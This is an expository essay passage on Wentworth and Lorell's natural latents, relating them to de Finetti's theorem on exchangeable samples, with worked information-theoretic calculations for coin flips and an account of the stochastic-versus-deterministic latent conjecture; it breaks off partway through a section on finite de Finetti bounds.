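# Exchangeable samples and de Finetti's theorem as a substitute for distance in defining abstractions

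## Why abstraction was defined by distance, and what could replace it

An abstraction is a short description of a complicated system that still supports good predictions about it. A street map of New York leaves out potholes and power lines, but people can still navigate with it. Temperature and pressure leave out the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas, but engineers can still use them to design engines. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has spent several years, mostly in online essays, trying to explain mathematically which short descriptions are good and why very different observers might arrive at the same ones.

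Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, reviewed this work as outsiders and found two claims in it that people tend to conflate. The first is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, and the second is that redundant or conserved information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. The reviewers thought it clear that most possible abstractions are useless and that no reasonable system would learn them, but they were less sure how much the abstractions of different systems overlap. Distance comes in with the mathematical claim, for reasons that are easiest to see in a gas.

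### Two chunks of gas

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* considers two small chunks of gas some way apart in a cylinder near equilibrium. An observer who measures either chunk learns the temperature, pressure and density of both, because these are the same throughout the cylinder. The observer learns almost nothing else about the other chunk, because countless collisions between the two scramble the finer details. By the ideal gas law, pressure is proportional to density times temperature, so any two of these quantities, such as temperature and pressure, determine the third.

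The chunks must not touch, because molecules on either side of a shared boundary collide in ways that temperature and pressure do not account for. The summary also depends on which chunks are chosen. For example, two cylinders can push against each other through a shared piston while the gas in each has its own density and temperature. Two chunks from the same cylinder then share temperature and pressure, but chunks from different cylinders share only pressure.

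### Information at a distance

Wentworth's early definition of abstraction generalizes the gas: the abstract description of a thing is whatever information about it still matters far away. He did not start there. *Public Static* (2020), his summary of the early work, begins with a looser idea. Fix a list of questions about the system, and call a summary good if it gives the same answers as the full description. For a gas the list is easy to write down, since it consists of macroscopic measurements. For a street map, or for the sentence "I am going to play tennis", the only list that comes to mind is "whatever the summary happens to have information about", and by that standard anything is a good map of any territory. Distance repairs this because it picks the questions without looking at the summary. In symbols, f(X) is a good summary of X if

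P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y far away from X.

Each variable has a neighbourhood of noisy variables around it, and two variables are "far apart" when neither lies in the other's neighbourhood, so any influence between them has to pass through those noisy variables. On a computer chip, the exact voltage in a transistor matters to components within a few microns, but further away only the 0 or 1 it represents matters.

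Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, from *Information at a Distance Is Mediated by Deterministic Constraints* (2021), explains why detail is lost over distance. For example, information about a hot toaster must pass through many layers of air to reach a thermometer across the room. Each layer can lose information about the toaster but can't add any, so the amount that gets through falls towards some limit, often zero. If the information is a single bit and each layer flips it with a probability of 1%, the bit is still right about 57% of the time after 100 layers, but only about 50% of the time after 500.

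Whatever survives an unlimited number of layers must pass from one to the next with no loss at all. The theorem identifies the only way this can happen. Write Mₙ for the state of layer n. Some function of one layer must equal some function of the next with certainty:

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

Wentworth calls such an equation a deterministic constraint. When the layers are successive moments in a closed box of gas, the energy, volume and number of molecules satisfy constraints of this kind, and an observer can work out the temperature, pressure and density from these three quantities.

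Wentworth points out a loophole, since the equation need only become exact in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two strings to match the length of an original, each with an independent random error, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each copy, and so on. No string exactly determines the length of its copies, but the average length of each generation determines the average of the next more and more closely, because independent errors cancel. Even after endless generations, the average estimates the original length with an error no worse than that of a single cut.

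Defining abstraction by distance relies on physics being local, with influences that travel through whatever lies in between. A folder of photographs has no such structure. Photograph 17 is no nearer to photograph 18 than to photograph 4,000, and the numbers may record only the order in which someone saved the files. No noisy medium lies between two pictures of bicycles, yet they have something in common that a concept of "bicycle" ought to capture. Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) leaves some room for such cases by describing abstractions as information relevant far away "in various senses", but a definition needs to specify one sense.

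Distance made the two chunks of gas independent except for a few shared quantities. If that independence is the useful part, a definition can require it directly.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain how the observed variables are related. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* gives the example of a field of tulips, which are red and under a metre tall, and sunflowers, which are yellow and mostly over a metre and a half. Height and colour correlate strongly across the field but not within either species. Species is the latent, and height and colour are conditionally independent given species: once you know that a plant is a sunflower, its exact shade of yellow doesn't help you guess its height. Height and colour are features of the same plant, so there is no meaningful distance between them.

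Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into two conditions. Write X₁, …, Xₙ for the observed parts and Λ for the latent. Mediation holds when the parts are independent given the latent:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · … · P(Xₙ | Λ).

Redundancy, in its strong form, holds when each part alone determines the latent, so that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) = … = fₙ(Xₙ).

Their example of redundancy is the colour of a bicycle in a picture, which a viewer can recover from any one of several small patches. The weak form requires only that the latent be recoverable when any one part is left out. For example, suppose the latent is a two-digit code and the three parts are its tens digit, its units digit, and the last digit of their sum. Any two parts determine the code, so weak redundancy holds, but no single part does, so strong redundancy fails. With only two parts, the weak and strong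 forms are equivalent, because leaving one part out leaves exactly one.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Temperature and pressure together are a natural latent over separated chunks of gas, and an organism's species is a natural latent over its height and colour.

Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. The mediation error is a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that would hold if mediation were exact:

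D( P(X, Λ) ‖ P(Λ) · P(X₁ | Λ) · … · P(Xₙ | Λ) ).

This is the average, over outcomes as they actually occur, of the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and it is zero only if the distributions agree. For two parts, it equals the information one part gives about the other once the latent is known. The redundancy error is the largest value of H(Λ | Xⱼ) over all the parts, where H(Λ | Xⱼ) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing part j. If the latent is a yes-or-no variable with even odds and a part gives the right answer 99% of the time, the error for that part is about 0.08 bits. Weak redundancy uses the same formula but conditions on all the parts except Xⱼ.

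*A Visual Guide* has a grid example that can be checked by hand. Two variables, X₁ and X₂, each take values from 1 to 10 with equal probability. Either both are in the lower half, 1 to 5, or both are in the upper half, and within a half they are independent. Learning X₁ cuts the possible values of X₂ from ten to five, so the variables share 1 bit. The latent is the half they are in. Given the half, the variables share no information, and each of them reveals the half, so both errors are zero.

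Other latents do worse. A constant is trivially redundant, but it contains too little to mediate. It leaves the shared bit unexplained, so its mediation error is 1 bit. The pair (X₁, X₂) mediates perfectly, but it contains too much to be redundant. X₁ alone leaves five candidates for X₂, so the redundancy error is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

Many sets of variables have no natural latent. Two parts have an exact one only if they are independent given the value of some constraint f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). The Telephone Theorem has an equation of the same form, but justifying it there required a long chain of noisy layers, while here it is a property that two variables may or may not have.

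### A mediator determines a redundant variable

The main result is that if a latent Λ mediates between the parts X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that, because Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, Λ must contain any information the two share. Each of X₁ and X₂ is enough to determine Λ′, so they share the information about Λ′. Λ must therefore contain that information too.

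In the exact case, this is nearly a proof. By redundancy, Λ′ equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). These two functions are independent given Λ because X₁ and X₂ are. Λ′ is therefore independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if it has a single value for each value of Λ.

The result also survives small errors. Let ε_med be the mediation error of Λ and ε_red the redundancy error of Λ′. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

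Wentworth and Lorell derive the bound with diagrams. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* restates the proof in terms of entropy, which allows a short derivation. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is the sum of the part that learning X₁ would remove and the part that would remain. The part that would remain is at most ε_red. The part that X₁ would remove is at most the information that X₁ shares, given Λ, with X₂ and Λ′ together. That information is the sum of what X₁ shares with X₂, which is at most ε_med, and what Λ′ adds once X₂ is known, which is at most ε_red.

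In the gas, let Λ′ be the answer to "is it hotter than 50 °C?" Either chunk is enough to determine Λ′, so Λ′ is redundant. Temperature and pressure mediate between the chunks, so by the theorem they must also determine Λ′, and they do. A complete record of every molecule in the gas between the chunks is vastly longer, but it also mediates, so it must determine Λ′ too.

Because a natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, the theorem implies that every other mediator determines it and that it determines every other redundant variable. It is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they contain the same information.

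### Why two observers can translate

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized the worry that two theories can agree on every prediction and still have entirely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell frame this worry using two observers, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to everything about X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂, and the two latents may look nothing alike. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent, being a mediator, determines it. Alice can be sure of this without knowing anything about how Bob thinks.

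Only a natural latent gives her this assurance. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. If Alice wants a latent that is a function of whatever Bob might pick, it has to be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means.

In the flower field, Alice sorts the plants into tulips and sunflowers. Bob sorts them into "snarks" and "boojums", with slightly different cut-offs for height and colour. He expects 51% of the plants to be snarks, while she expects half to be tulips. His snarks correspond to her tulips, but only approximately, because their predictions differ a little.

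The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but Alice and Bob still have to find it. They also have to agree beforehand on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Assuming they agree is reasonable for two chunks of gas, but much less so for a collection of samples.

### Samples in place of places

These definitions don't refer to space. Wentworth and Lorell note that they usually picture the observed parts as separated in space or time, but that the mathematics doesn't require it. The parts could also be photographs of bicycles or flips of a coin. Two samples count as "far apart" if they are independent given a shared latent. For the gas, we have physical reasons to expect that kind of independence. For samples, the usual place to look for such reasons is symmetry.

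Samples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when each is drawn independently from the same distribution. Rolls of a die known to be fair are i.i.d., so after ten sixes in a row the chance of another is still one in six.

Samples are exchangeable when their joint probability stays the same under any reordering. For example, a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws one at random and flips it twice. Heads then tails has probability 0.09, and so does tails then heads, so the flips are exchangeable. They are not independent, because a head on one flip is evidence that the coin is the one that favours heads. Two heads have probability 0.41, compared with 0.25 for independent flips of a fair coin. Given which coin was drawn, the flips are i.i.d., so the coin's identity plays the role that temperature and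 pressure played for the gas.

The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that the pattern is general. If samples are infinitely exchangeable, meaning that they can be the start of an endless exchangeable sequence, then they are i.i.d. given some directing distribution, which is usually unknown. Where the theorem applies, this distribution serves as a mediator, and no notion of distance is needed. The theorem does not guarantee redundancy, however. Before any flip there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin was drawn from the bag, and after one flip 0.47 bits remain.

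## A coin of unknown bias

Suppose someone flips a bent coin repeatedly. Nobody knows its bias towards heads, but everyone agrees that the order of the results doesn't matter, so every sequence of seven heads and three tails is equally probable. De Finetti's theorem shows that holding this view for any number of flips implies a hidden variable that behaves like the coin's bias. The coin is also simple enough that one can calculate, in bits, how well its bias meets the two conditions for a natural latent.

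### The theorem

Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. An endless sequence of 0s and 1s is exchangeable if and only if there is a probability distribution μ over the numbers θ from 0 to 1 such that, for every string of n results containing s heads,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ μ(dθ).

The right-hand side describes picking a bias θ at random from the mixing distribution μ, then flipping a coin with that bias n times. For the bag of two coins, μ puts probability ½ on 0.9 and ½ on 0.1, so the formula gives ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41 as the probability of two heads.

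By the theorem, the fraction of heads also converges to a limit Θ with probability 1. This limit has distribution μ, and given Θ the flips are i.i.d. with probability Θ of heads.

The easy half of the theorem is that any mixture of i.i.d. flips is exchangeable. The formula depends on the results only through n and s, so reordering them doesn't change their probability. The surprising half is the converse, that every infinite exchangeable sequence of flips is a mixture of i.i.d. flips.

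### The proof

If a run of N exchangeable flips contains k heads, every arrangement of those heads among the N positions is equally likely. The first n flips, where n is much smaller than N, therefore behave like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, k of them red.

Now suppose the person does put each ball back. The draws become independent, and the probability of a particular string with s reds is exactly (k/N)ˢ(1 − k/N)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The two ways of drawing can differ only if the same ball comes up twice, and the chance of that is at most n(n − 1)/2N. So

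|P(x₁, …, xₙ | k heads in N) − (k/N)ˢ(1 − k/N)ⁿ⁻ˢ| ≤ n(n − 1)/2N.

For the first ten flips in a run of a million, the difference is below 0.00005. So the first few flips of a long run are almost i.i.d. given the run's fraction of heads.

It remains to show that this fraction approaches a limit. Let F_N be the fraction of heads in the first N flips, and let M be larger than N. Multiplying out the squares and using exchangeability gives

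E[(F_N − F_M)²] = P(X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0) × (1/N − 1/M).

Heads-then-tails has the same probability as tails-then-heads, so neither can exceed 1/2, and the right-hand side is less than 1/(2N). After 10,000 flips, the root-mean-square gap between the current fraction of heads and any later one is less than about 0.007. The fractions therefore converge in mean square to a limit Θ, and a slightly longer argument gives convergence with probability 1.

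Finally, keep n fixed and let N grow without end. The bound n(n − 1)/2N goes to zero and k/N goes to Θ. The bound holds separately for every value of k, so it still holds if we consider only runs whose fraction of heads falls in some chosen range. In the limit,

P(x₁, …, xₙ | Θ) = Θˢ(1 − Θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ,

and averaging over Θ gives de Finetti's formula. The mixing distribution is also unique, because it has to be the distribution of the limiting fraction, which the probabilities of the flips already fix.

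The argument needs N to grow for ever, so it does not cover a finite population such as a deck of cards.

Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the theorem in 1955 to samples of almost any kind, including measurements and images. Roy (2014), in *Nonparametric Bayesian statistics with exchangeable random structures*, gives the general version in a form close to the one for coins. For any set A of possible values, let ν(A) be the long-run fraction of samples that fall in A. Together, these fractions make up the directing distribution ν, and the samples are i.i.d. given ν. For a coin, the fraction of heads alone specifies ν.

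### An urn that contains no bias

A Pólya urn has no bias that exists before the draws, whereas we naturally think of a bent coin's bias as existing before the flips and producing them. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats. After n draws, of which s were red, the chance that the next ball is red is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For example, after red, black, red, red, black, it is 4/7.

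Every draw depends on all the draws before it, and yet the sequence is exchangeable. The probability of red, red, black is ½ × ⅔ × ¼ = 1/12, and the probability of black, red, red is ½ × ⅓ × 2/4, which is also 1/12. For a general string, Roy multiplies out these factors and finds

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!,

which depends only on the number of reds. This is exactly the value of ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dθ over the interval from 0 to 1, so the mixing distribution of the urn is uniform. An observer who sees only the colours cannot distinguish the urn from a coin whose maker chose its bias uniformly at random.

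The urn has no preset bias, and its mix of colours changes with every draw. The share of red may settle near 0.2 in one run and near 0.7 in another. De Finetti's theorem still supplies a variable Θ, the long-run share of red, and the draws are i.i.d. given Θ. This share is a property of the whole infinite sequence and is not stored in the urn in advance.

De Finetti himself went further and, as Roy describes him, rejected the idea of a parameter altogether. He held that people should assign probabilities only to things they can observe, and that a quantity such as the limiting frequency then follows from the symmetry of those probabilities. On this view, a person who calls a sequence exchangeable is expressing certainty that the order of the data is irrelevant. According to Roy, the person only has to be unwilling to set an upper limit on the number of samples, and does not need to believe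 in endless sequences.

### From the theorem to a natural latent

By de Finetti's theorem, any two disjoint groups of flips are independent given Θ, but the theorem doesn't establish redundancy. For infinite sequences, redundancy follows from the law of large numbers, since the fraction of heads in i.i.d. flips converges to their bias.

The odd-numbered flips and the even-numbered flips form two infinite batches. Given Θ, each batch is i.i.d. with bias Θ, so the fraction of heads in each batch converges to Θ. Each batch alone therefore determines Θ exactly, and Θ is an exact natural latent between the two batches, with zero error on both conditions. The same holds for the Pólya urn, where the odd-numbered draws alone determine the eventual share of red, and for any exchangeable samples if we replace the fraction of heads with the directing distribution.

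Deleting the first million flips, or any other finite number, also leaves the limiting fraction of heads unchanged. *Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem* defines the tail of a sequence as the information that remains available from the nth sample onwards, however large n is, so the limiting fraction is tail information.

Because a mediator determines any redundant variable, any other variable that makes the two batches conditionally independent must determine Θ. Roy lists a narrower version among the uniqueness properties of de Finetti's theorem: if the samples are i.i.d. given some variable θ, then the directing distribution is a function of θ. A complete description of the coin's shape and metal might be such a variable, and if so, one can calculate the bias from it. The natural latents result also covers mediators that do not make the flips i.i.d., such as a list of every result in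 the odd batch.

The link between the two theories came up in an online discussion in 2025. A reader observed that all the published examples of natural latents seemed to be samples, or bundles of samples, that were i.i.d. given the latent, and asked whether the large literature on de Finetti's theorem might help. The reader half doubted it, because that literature derives conditional independence from symmetry, while the open problem under discussion was how to derive one conditional independence from another. A proponent of natural latents replied that conditional independence "by itself doesn't buy us much of interest" without the redundancy condition. The reply also described the samples as i.i.d. given the latent, and the reader pointed out that mediation requires them to be independent given the latent but not identically distributed. For example, two coins could have different biases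 that determine each other, and a natural latent could still exist between batches of their flips. The proponent agreed.

Exchangeability is thus one way of obtaining mediation, and a natural latent does not need it.

### Two flips

A single flip gives very little information about the bias. If the observed parts are just the first two flips, an exact redundant variable must be computable from either flip alone, with the same result. Unless the coin always lands the same way, all four pairs of results are possible, so only a constant qualifies. A constant mediates only if the flips are independent, and flips of a coin with unknown bias are not.

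Approximate latents do little better. With a uniform mixing distribution, two flips agree two-thirds of the time and share only 0.08 bits. A constant is then nearly a natural latent, with an error equal to those 0.08 bits, but only because there is almost nothing to explain. In the bag of coins with biases 0.9 and 0.1, the two flips share 0.32 bits, which a constant leaves unexplained. Using the coin's identity as the latent explains them, but one flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is. The two errors are equal, at 0.4 bits, when the biases are about 0.92 and 0.08, and the coin's identity is the better latent only when the biases are more extreme than that.

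### Two batches of 1,000 flips

The usual remedy is to treat many flips as one observed part. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* does this with a biased die rolled in two batches of 1,000. Either batch is enough to estimate the bias "to reasonable precision". For a coin, we can calculate how well this works. Call the batches A and B, and let the mixing distribution be uniform.

The first step is to find how much n flips reveal about the bias. If the true bias is θ, the observed fraction of heads typically misses it by about σ = √(θ(1 − θ)/n), and after the flips an observer's uncertainty about the bias is close to a normal curve with that spread. Such a curve has an entropy of log₂(σ√(2πe)) bits, and the uniform distribution that the observer began with has an entropy of zero. The information gained is the difference between the two. Averaging over all values of θ, it comes to

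I(Θ; n flips) ≈ ½ log₂(n × e/2π),

where I(Θ; n flips) stands for the number of bits that the flips provide about Θ. This is 4.38 bits for 1,000 flips and 4.88 bits for 2,000. The exact expression is log₂(n + 1), plus the average of log₂ C(n, s) over all s from 0 to n, minus (n/2) log₂ e, where C(n, s) is the number of ways to arrange s heads among n flips. It gives the same two values to two decimal places.

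Because the batches are independent given Θ, whatever they share is information about Θ, and one can count the overlap:

I(A; B) = I(Θ; A) + I(Θ; B) − I(Θ; A and B together) = 4.38 + 4.38 − 4.88 = 3.88 bits.

The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, roughly enough to tell which of 15 equally likely ranges the bias falls in. The bias accounts for all of this shared information, so its mediation error is zero.

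Redundancy is harder to satisfy. Measured as H(Θ | A), the uncertainty about the latent after one batch, the error is infinite, because the bias has endlessly many digits and 1,000 flips fix only the first one or two. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a milder condition, which asks only that the second batch add little about the latent once the first is known. Its error is

I(Θ; B | A) = 4.88 − 4.38 = 0.50 bits.

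The redundancy error of half a bit is small compared with the 3.9 bits of shared information, but it does not shrink as the batches grow. Doubling the number of flips always divides the spread σ by √2, which gives the observer half a bit more information about the bias, whether the count goes from 1,000 to 2,000 or from a million to two million. The shared information grows by one bit each time the batches become four times as long. Two batches of a million flips share 8.9 bits, and the redundancy error is still 0.5 bits.

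Unequal batches don't help. If A has length a and B has length b, the error for A is ½ log₂(1 + b/a), so shortening B reduces the error for A but increases the error for B by more.

The extra half bit is consistent with the exact result for endless batches, where the error is zero, because it concerns ever finer digits of the bias as the batches grow. With 1,000 flips in each batch, B sharpens the observer's estimate in the second decimal place, and with a million flips, in the fourth. Either batch alone eventually makes any particular digit certain, but at every finite length there is some digit that two batches determine better than one.

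The redundancy error is about half a bit for each free parameter, meaning each number that can vary independently in describing the directing distribution. A six-sided die has five, since the six probabilities add up to 1. Its bias therefore has a redundancy error of about 2.5 bits over two equal batches. For comparison, two batches of 1,000 rolls share roughly 15 bits under a uniform mixing distribution. Roy notes that a normal distribution takes two numbers to describe and an arbitrary distribution over the real numbers takes infinitely many. The half-bit rule gives no finite error for an arbitrary distribution, and the error depends on how much of the distribution a batch of a given size can resolve.

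The mixing distribution also affects these figures. With the bag of two coins, a batch of 1,000 flips would point to the wrong coin less than once in 10²⁰⁰ tries, so the coin's identity is practically an exact natural latent. Data from a single coin cannot determine which mixing distribution is right because, as Roy says, even an endless sequence of flips gives only one draw from it.

Weak redundancy is far easier to satisfy. If each of 1,000 flips is a separate part, leaving one out loses ½ log₂(1000/999), or about 0.0007 bits. But the general theorem for many parts adds up the errors of all of them, and 1,000 errors of 0.0007 bits come to about 0.7 bits. Grouping the flips into two batches avoids that sum.

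### Which side the coin favours

The question of whether heads or tails came up more often in a large batch of flips does have a nearly redundant answer. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and computes the median of the results, which answers this question. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is almost fair, both batches have the same median. With a uniform mixing distribution, the uncertainty about the first median after seeing the second batch is 0.058 bits.

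A rough calculation explains the number. The two medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of ½. Under a uniform distribution, the bias falls in that range about 6% of the time, and in those cases the uncertainty is close to one bit.

The bias mediates perfectly between the batches, so by the theorem the uncertainty about the median given the bias is at most twice 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is 0.04 bits, so the bound is correct but about three times too large.

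The median is still a poor natural latent, because it captures only which side the coin favours and leaves unexplained about 2.9 of the 3.9 bits that the batches share.

### Low-order digits

The exact fraction of heads in all 2,000 flips, which a statistician would use to estimate the bias, contains more information than the median but fails mediation. Suppose there were 1,043 heads in total and batch A had 530. Batch B must then have had exactly 513. Given the total, each batch's count determines the other's, so the batches are strongly dependent, but mediation requires them to be independent.

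The error is easy to calculate because every total from 0 to 2,000 is equally likely when the mixing distribution is uniform. Given the exact total, the batches still share 5.1 bits of information, more than the 3.9 bits they share without it, so the total is a worse mediator than a constant. It also has a redundancy error of 6.1 bits, because one batch leaves the other's count uncertain.

The last digits of the fraction cause the trouble. The first digit or two reflect the coin's bias and would be nearly the same in another 2,000 flips. The remaining digits depend on these particular flips, so they don't help predict a third batch, but they let anyone who has one of the first two batches find the number of heads in the other by subtraction.

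We can fix this by replacing the fraction of heads with a random draw from the posterior distribution of the bias given the 2,000 results. For a nearly fair coin, the draw typically differs from the fraction by about 0.011, or 22 heads in 2,000. This small random error makes the number mediate perfectly, because the number then has exactly the same joint distribution with the flips as the true bias has.

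We can also round the bias by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into equal ranges and letting the latent be the range that contains the bias. The figures below are for two batches of 1,000 flips and use a normal approximation. Redundancy error here means the uncertainty about the latent after seeing one batch.

| Latent | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 3.9 |
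| Which half the bias is in | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Which of 10 ranges | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Which of 20 ranges | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Which of 100 ranges | 2.3 | under 0.02 |
| The exact bias | infinite | 0 |
| The exact number of heads in both batches | 6.1 | 5.1 |

Wide ranges are easy to identify from one batch, but the batches still share information about where in the range the bias lies. Narrow ranges account for nearly everything the batches share, but 1,000 flips cannot pick out the right one. With 16 ranges, the two errors are about equal, at half a bit each. "Reasonable precision" for 1,000 flips is therefore a little coarser than the nearest 5%, and even the best choice of precision leaves non-negligible errors.

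The best number of ranges also depends on the batch size. With a million flips in each batch, ten ranges would be almost perfectly redundant but would leave about 5.6 bits unexplained. For a latent of fixed precision, more data improves redundancy but worsens mediation.

### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

A natural latent must mediate and be redundant, and redundancy has two versions. In a stochastic natural latent, each part adds little information about the latent once the other part is known, meaning that I(Λ; B | A) and I(Λ; A | B) are small. In a deterministic natural latent, each part alone nearly determines the latent, meaning that H(Λ | A) and H(Λ | B) are small. Since I(Λ; B | A) ≤ H(Λ | A) and I(Λ; A | B) ≤ H(Λ | B), every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, with errors no larger.

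The exact bias is a stochastic natural latent, with errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 bits, but it is far from deterministic. A reader of one of the forum posts gave another example. The temperature of a room might explain both whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If knowing either sign makes the other uninformative about the temperature, then temperature is a stochastic natural latent, even though neither sign reveals the exact temperature. The obvious deterministic replacement is whether the room is above or below the temperature at which the mirror fogs, but this works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperature.

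When the errors are exactly zero, a deterministic replacement always exists. The possible values of A and B fall into separate blocks, as in the 10-by-10 grid, and the parts are independent within each block. The block's label is a deterministic natural latent. Pairing the label with an irrelevant coin toss gives a stochastic natural latent that no observed part determines, but removing the toss recovers the label.

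Whether this still holds with small errors turned out to be a hard question. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a stochastic natural latent with small errors implies a deterministic one with comparably small errors, and in April 2025 offered $500 for a proof. The conjecture matters to them because deterministic latents have simpler mathematics and tighter bounds, while stochastic ones are easier to look for in data.

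In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The first step replaces the latent with a new value drawn at random using only one of the observed parts. The other part then adds no information about the new latent, so one of the three errors is exactly zero. The proof next considers Pareto optimal latents, for which no change can reduce one error without increasing another. Wentworth and Lorell showed that if two values of such a latent are compatible with the same observation, both give identical predictions about one of the parts. Merging all such values increases none of the errors and leaves each observation compatible with only one value, which makes the latent deterministic.

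The first step needed a guarantee that redrawing the latent would not greatly increase the other errors. Wentworth and Lorell had argued for this a day earlier in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen worked through the proof to learn the method, and after about 20 hours they found that the guarantee was false. They describe this in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026).

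The mistake was to use an approximation of Kullback-Leibler divergence that is accurate only when the ratio of the probabilities is close to 1. The argument scaled two sets of probabilities down towards zero, which made the differences between them tiny but left their ratios unchanged. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 still differ by a factor of two after both are divided by a million. In Harwood and Gillen's first counterexample, the error was more than ten times the larger of the two original redundancy errors, and in later ones, which Lorell helped to strengthen, this multiple could be arbitrarily large.

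Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the step. In October 2025, Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* proved a version that measures error with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. Under this measure, redrawing the latent leaves each error no larger than five times the sum of the original three. One reader suggested that the change helps because Kullback-Leibler divergence gives little weight to outcomes that are rare under the original distribution, even if they become common after the redraw, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence weights outcomes by their probability under both distributions. Lorell was unsure whether the Jensen-Shannon divergence was the right measure for natural latents in general.

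The proof failed, but the conjecture remained open, and the numerical evidence favoured it. Harwood and Gillen searched for the worst cases by computer. When both observed variables had two possible values, the sum of the three errors for the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times the sum for the best stochastic one. With three possible values each, most of the worst cases were near 1.79.

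They also tried a direct approach using three easy deterministic latents that exist for any two variables, namely a constant, a copy of the first variable and a copy of the second. A reader showed that the best of these can be much worse than the best stochastic latent. If two strings of random bits have identical first halves and unrelated second halves, the shared half is an exact natural latent, but each of the three easy latents has an error as large as the whole shared half.

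Lorell settled the matter in August 2026 by publishing a new proof, after spending about a month getting language models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof shows that, for any two variables with finitely many values, some function of them has deterministic errors whose sum is at most 1,771 times the sum of the errors of any stochastic latent. Other contributors have since reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, and extended the result to more than two variables. The constant cannot be lower than about 1.95, and Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5. The proof gives little insight into why the result is true, and Lorell did not try to write it out in prose.

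Two batches of 1,000 coin flips share 3.9 bits, so a constant latent already has a total error of 3.9 bits. A guarantee with a factor of 96 improves on that only if the stochastic errors add up to less than about 0.04 bits, and for the coin's bias they add up to 1 bit. Rounding does much better than the guarantee: with ten ranges, the three deterministic errors add up to about 1.6 bits, or 1.6 times the stochastic total.

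## A shuffled file of samples

De Finetti's theorem applies to infinite exchangeable sequences, but every real dataset is finite. For short exchangeable sequences, its conclusion can be false.

### One red card and one black card

When one red card and one black card are shuffled and turned over, red then black has probability ½, and so does black then red, so the cards are exchangeable. They are not a mixture of i.i.d. draws, however. If they were, they would behave like two flips of a coin with some unknown probability θ of red. The first card is red half the time, so θ would average ½. The probability of two reds would be the average of θ², which is at least the square of the average, ¼. But there is only one red card, so two reds never occur. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) credits the example to the statistician Persi Diaconis.

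Cards drawn without replacement from a two-coloured deck are not a mixture of i.i.d. samples, because their colours are negatively correlated. Each red card drawn makes the next less likely to be red, and in a deck of n cards the correlation between any two is −1/(n − 1). In a mixture of i.i.d. samples, the covariance between two samples equals the variance of the mean they share, which cannot be negative.

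The mixture formula can still be exact if some of the weights are allowed to be negative. *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Kerns and Székely, 2006) proves this for finite exchangeable samples of any kind. For the two cards, the weights are 2 on a fair coin, −½ on a coin that always lands red and −½ on one that always lands black. This gives two reds probability 2 × ¼ − ½ = 0 and red then black probability 2 × ¼ = ½, which matches the cards. The formula is useful in calculations, but a signed mixture does not supply a latent, because a hidden variable cannot take a value with probability −½.

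### Drawing with and without replacement

Shuffling the n items in a data file, with every order equally likely, produces an exchangeable sequence whatever the items are. The first k items are then k draws from the file without replacement. Draws with replacement would be i.i.d. from the file's empirical distribution, which gives each value a probability equal to its share of the file. Finite de Finetti theorems bound the difference between these two ways of drawing when k is much smaller than n.

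The simplest bound extends the argument about repeated balls from the proof for coins. Let q be the probability that k draws with replacement all land on different positions in the file:

q = n! / ((n − k)! nᵏ).

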